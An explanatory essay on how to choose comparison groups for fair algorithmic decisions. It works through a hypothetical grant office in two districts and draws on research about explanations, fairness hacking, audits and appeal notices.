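*Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (Robert, Pierce and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary company where Bob and Sue manage departments and are equally qualified for a raise. Sue took six months of maternity leave last year, so software that compares their annual sales would rank her below Bob. Robert and colleagues suggest excluding the leave period from the calculation, or comparing Sue with other employees who took a similar amount of leave.

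These remedies can give different answers. Suppose Bob sold 120 units in twelve months and Sue sold 66 in the six she worked. Sue sold 11 per month worked and Bob sold 10, so she has at least as good a case for a raise. But if the company never gives raises to people who have taken leave, comparing Sue only with others who took leave would show nothing wrong. Correcting the measure and keeping Bob in the comparison is usually safer.

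The relief office can likewise adjust incomes for local prices and rank all eight households together, or compare Port households only with each other. If prices in Port are 20% higher than in Hill, an income of 110 there buys what about 92 buys in Hill, so the Hill household on 80 is still poorer. If they are 40% higher, 110 buys what 79 buys in Hill, and the Port household should get the grant. The switch happens when Port's prices are 37.5% above Hill's, because 110/80 = 1.375. The office can check prices, but if it ranks households within each district, the household on 110 gets the grant whatever the prices are.

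### Everyone the office could have paid

Another approach is to include in the comparison group everyone whose award the same body decides, because people can demand a justification from whoever had the power to treat them differently. Both Nagel's argument about states and the European single-source rule on equal pay rely on this idea.

One office controls all four grants in Hill and Port, so all eight households belong in the comparison. If the government had given each district two grants and forbidden the office to move them, the office could compare households only within a district. The Hill household on 80 would still have a complaint, but should take it to the government. An office that chooses among households should therefore compare households, and a ministry that divides money among districts should compare the districts' needs.

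A government can evade this test by splitting an office in two, much as an employer can avoid pay comparisons by outsourcing its cleaners. The test also doesn't account for need. It includes the household with an income of 180, which does no harm when the office chooses the households with the lowest incomes but would matter if it measured need against average income. The test works best alongside a test of who has a claim.

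### The choice of the people affected

Hertweck and colleagues would leave the choice of groups and claims to representatives of the people affected, possibly with help from experts, because that choice depends on values rather than technical skill. Their lending example uses real German credit records, but they made up the representatives' answers, so it doesn't show what real borrowers would choose.

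A vote in Hill and Port might not help much. Six of the eight households get the same result under both rankings, and the other two have opposite interests. If everyone voted for their own district's advantage, the result would be a tie. The office would also have to decide whom to invite, and a meeting of applicants would leave out poor households that had never heard of the grant. The office could limit the influence of self-interest by holding the discussion before anyone knew who would gain, and by asking people for reasons instead of counting votes.

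### How much people's own comparisons should count

One practical reason to use the comparisons that people already make is that a scheme the public rejects may not survive. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports that a public outcry derailed an algorithm for predicting juvenile delinquency in St. Paul, Minnesota, because people feared it was biased against children of colour. Robert and colleagues cite research linking unfairness at work to less effort and higher turnover. People may also know things that the office doesn't, as Indonesian villagers did about their neighbours. Officials who spend public money arguably owe some respect to the public's idea of fairness.

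The main objection is that people's sense of whether they are treated fairly can be wrong in either direction. They get used to poor terms, as the experiments in Zurich suggest, and they may resent a neighbour's small advantage more than a stranger's large one.

People's own results also strongly affect how fair they judge an algorithm to be. Wang and colleagues told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk that the site was trying out an algorithm for awarding "Masters" status, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Some workers saw error rates that were nearly equal across groups, while others saw very unequal ones, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Each worker then received a pass or a fail. Failing lowered the average fairness rating by 1.03 points on a 7-point scale, while unequal error rates lowered it by only 0.40. If the relief office asked refused households whether its ranking was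 fair, many answers would mostly reflect the refusal.

Selfishness may not fully explain why workers who failed gave lower ratings. Those who expected to pass had reason to doubt the algorithm, and they were right to, because Wang and colleagues had assigned the results at random. But even workers who expected to fail gave lower ratings when they did.

People's comparisons should therefore count as evidence, but they shouldn't decide who gets a grant. If Port residents say that Hill is a bad comparison because rents there are much lower, the office should check the rents. If they say only that they dislike Hill getting three grants, that is no reason to take one from a poorer household. When two comparison groups are about equally defensible, it seems reasonable to use the one more people accept, provided the office asks both districts.

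### Explanations that mention other people

Once an office has chosen a group, it has to decide what to tell applicants. Two early sets of experiments tested explanations that referred to other people. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote imaginary cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or a cheap insurance premium. They explained the decisions in four ways:

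- how much each fact about the person had counted for or against them
- what would have had to be different for the person to succeed
- what had happened to a similar person in the past
- how often people of the same age, sex or income group had each outcome

In one case, a car insurer refused Sarah its lowest premium and told her about Claire, a similar driver who had an accident the following year. In interviews with 19 people, some objected to this kind of reasoning because the other person might have had problems of their own. Group statistics also annoyed people, partly because they didn't show what the person being judged could do next.

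Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In the larger one, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation, or none, across 12 cases. The style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In the smaller one, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, and the differences were much clearer. Explanations that cited a similar person got lower ratings than those that listed what would have had to change for a different outcome. An applicant usually gets a single letter, which is closer to the larger experiment, so the style may affect ratings less than the smaller experiment suggests.

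A useful explanation should also help people notice a bad decision. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested this with 160 Mechanical Turk workers and a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They generated the same four kinds of explanation automatically. Each worker judged six defendants, including two for whom changing the defendant's race had changed the original model's prediction. Half the workers saw a model trained on data processed to reduce this bias.

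Explanations that cited similar cases again got slightly lower fairness ratings than those based on group statistics or the weight of each factor, though the differences were only marginally significant. But workers distinguished the race-sensitive cases from the others more clearly when the explanation was about the individual defendant, so the explanations rated fairest were not the best for finding unfairness. Telling workers that a defendant would have got a better prediction if he had been white was especially effective, except among the third who saw nothing wrong with using race.

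The relief office could use the same kind of statement. Under the district ranking, it could tell the Hill household on 80, "If you had lived in Port, you would have received a grant." That would probably lower the household's opinion of the ranking, but it would also show the household exactly what to challenge.

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed groups how an algorithm had divided goods among all their members. Seeing everyone's results made the division seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. Letting the group adjust the division improved perceived fairness more reliably. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to people realising that no division was perfect and moving goods to suit their circumstances. Hundreds of applicants for scarce grants can't renegotiate the list the way a few people dividing goods among themselves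 can.

Newer research mostly supports explaining decisions. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) found that explanations made people feel better informed and that being able to contest the decision made the process seem fairer. Human oversight had no clear effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which explanations significantly narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions.

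These results are still mainly about how fair decisions seem. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, telling people that the organisation published details of the algorithm did not raise their ratings overall, and it made them judge unequal error rates more harshly. That is a problem for an office that wants approval, but a critic would want transparency to have this effect.

### How an owner can choose a flattering group

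Owners of a system often choose which comparisons to publish, so they can look for one that makes the system seem fair. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) named this practice after "p-hacking", in which researchers try many analyses and report only the statistically significant results. An owner can add or remove groups under the same measure of fairness, or look for a more favourable measure for the same groups.

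Meding and Hagendorff tested a model trained on an American survey of medical spending. Of 12 measures, four made the model appear biased against white people and eight made it appear biased against Black people. The model's owner could pick either result.

Correcting for the number of traits tested protects against false alarms, but it can also help an owner hide a problem. When auditors test many traits, some gaps will appear by chance, so they demand stronger evidence for each one. A simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. On one of Meding and Hagendorff's measures, the gap between racial groups was 12.1 percentage points. With race as the only test, the plausible range was 0.3 to 23.8 points, which excludes zero. After a correction for 134 traits, the range ran from 33.4 points in the same direction to 9.3 points in the other, so the gap could have been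 chance. An owner who wanted that result could add irrelevant traits to the audit. This is a good reason to choose the groups before looking at the results, as Meding and Hagendorff recommend.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much a model's fairness score can change when only the evaluation changes. They trained 61,440 versions of a model to predict which Americans had public health insurance, then evaluated each in 28 ways. They compared every racial group separately or only the largest group with everyone else, kept or dropped the smallest groups, and used the whole test population or one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles. The fairness score ranged from 0, for equal error rates across groups, to 1, for the largest possible gap.

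For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. These figures probably exaggerate how much freedom an honest auditor has. The smallest racial group made up only about 0.01% of the data, so a couple of mistakes could produce an enormous gap, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving groups out. The study shows that a single fairness score means little unless the reader knows how the auditor chose the groups and the population, but it can't show how often real companies choose evaluations dishonestly.

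### Reporting results under every defensible group

Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the results of all evaluations, so that nobody can show only the best one. Meding and Hagendorff are more cautious, because different measures express different ideas of fairness and may contradict each other. They would report only well-justified measures, and would require anyone who reports all of them to explain why some don't count.

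A sensible compromise is for the relief office to report every comparison it could honestly defend. It should list these comparisons, with a reason for each, before it runs the ranking, and publish any it later drops. Only the households on 80 and 110 get different results under the joint and district rankings, so the office needs to justify its choice between those two but doesn't need to reopen every decision.

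| Comparison | Which of the two gets the fourth grant | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Both districts together | 80 | One fund pays for the grants, and prices are similar |
| Each district separately | 110 | Each district paid for its own two grants |
| Both districts, adjusted for prices | 80, unless Port's prices are more than 37.5% higher | Reliable price data |
| Each household's income last year | 110 | The grant is meant to cushion sudden losses |

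If prices are similar, two rows favor each household. Counting the rows as votes would be a mistake, because an official could add three more versions of the district ranking and give the household on 110 a majority. The judgment should depend on whether the facts in the last column are true.

Software can run each ranking, compare the lists and flag the households whose results differ for a person to review. The office should publish how many results depend on the choice of group, which in a programme with 10,000 applicants might be 50 or 3,000.

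The report should also include the figures behind any summary. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that a fairness measure can improve because a system has become worse for everyone. Similarly, switching to the district ranking makes the impact ratio look perfect, even though a poorer household loses its grant. Readers would notice that loss only if the report showed who gained and who lost.

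Results close to a pass mark need a margin of error as well. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examined whether changes in how a computer carries out a model's calculations could change a fairness audit's verdict. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the margin of error included the pass mark, and in none of the 43 where it didn't.

### A notice for the household on 110

Suppose the office uses the joint ranking and finds that prices are about 5% higher in Port. It could send the household on 110 this notice:

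> We are sorry that we cannot give you a grant this year. We had four grants for Hill and Port, and we gave them to the households with the lowest incomes. We ranked the two districts together because one fund pays for all the grants. Prices in Port are about 5% higher than in Hill, which is not enough to change your result. Your income on our records is 110. Five of the eight households had lower incomes, and every household we paid had an income below 100. We did not count last year's income, because this grant is for households with low incomes now. If we had ranked Port separately, you would have received a grant, and we would have refused a household with a lower income than yours. You can appeal within 30 days online, by phone, by post or in person. You can tell us if your income or our price figures are wrong, or if you think we should have ranked the districts separately. A person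 who did not work on this decision will review your appeal and can change the result.

The household may not like this answer, but it can check the reasons. If rents in Port have doubled since the office collected its price data, the household knows that this matters. If Port's own residents paid for two of the grants, the office's reason for ranking the districts together is wrong. The reviewer needs the power to reconsider the ranking itself, because an appeal that can correct only the income figure would leave the most disputed choice unreviewed.

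If a language model writes the notice, the office should have it use the recorded ranking and reasons, because the model's own account of which standard it applied may not match what the system did.

No experiment has tested the notice as a whole, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

| Part of the notice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Comparison group and reason | Proposed only |
| Position in the group | The Finnish experiment tested rank information, but about people's incomes and not about refused grants |
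| What would have changed the result | Binns and colleagues and Dodge and colleagues tested similar statements, using other people's cases |
| Result under another group | Researchers have done this in audits, but its use in letters to applicants is only a proposal |
| Route of appeal | *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* found that a way to contest decisions made the process seem fairer |

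An office could test the full notice by sending it to a random half of refused applicants and a short refusal to the rest. The office should count how many wrong decisions each group's appeals correct and not rely on satisfaction ratings alone, since applicants might rate a letter highly just because it is comforting.

### Privacy, gaming and overload

In a small group, even a rank can give away private information. If the household on 110 learned from the notice that it had the second-lowest income in Port, and knew that two of its three neighbours were well off, it could work out that the third was poorer. The sample notice reduces this risk by leaving out the exact rank in Port and describing successful incomes as "below 100" instead of giving the highest, which was 90. With only eight households, some risk remains. Robert and colleagues describe the same conflict in a workplace, where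 Sue needs to know what similar colleagues earn but the company may not want to reveal their pay or whether they took leave. One solution is to give applicants approximate figures and let an independent reviewer check the exact ones.

Small groups cause a separate problem in audits, because chance can easily create or hide a gap. *Same Model, Different People* calculates selection rates only for groups with at least 100 test records. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and warns that a weak test is not evidence of equal treatment. These limits are a poor reason to withhold an applicant's rank, because a rank is a count and has no sampling error. The household on 110 has a higher income than five others, and only privacy would justify reporting that less precisely.

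Disclosure might also help people cheat. One person interviewed by Binns and colleagues worried that applicants would learn how an algorithm worked and manipulate it. This risk depends on the comparison group. Under the district ranking, the Hill household on 80 could get a grant by registering an address in Port, where it would have the lowest income, but a false address would gain it nothing under the joint ranking. An office that publishes a district ranking should therefore check addresses carefully. People can understate their incomes under either ranking, and may well try even if the office doesn't disclose the comparison group.

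Long explanations can confuse people, and participants' comments in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* showed a tension between understanding a decision and getting too much information about it. The relief office can keep its letters to six of the eight households short, because they need only one sentence saying that both rankings gave the same result. It can explain the alternative ranking only to the two households whose results it would change, and publish the full table of comparisons separately.
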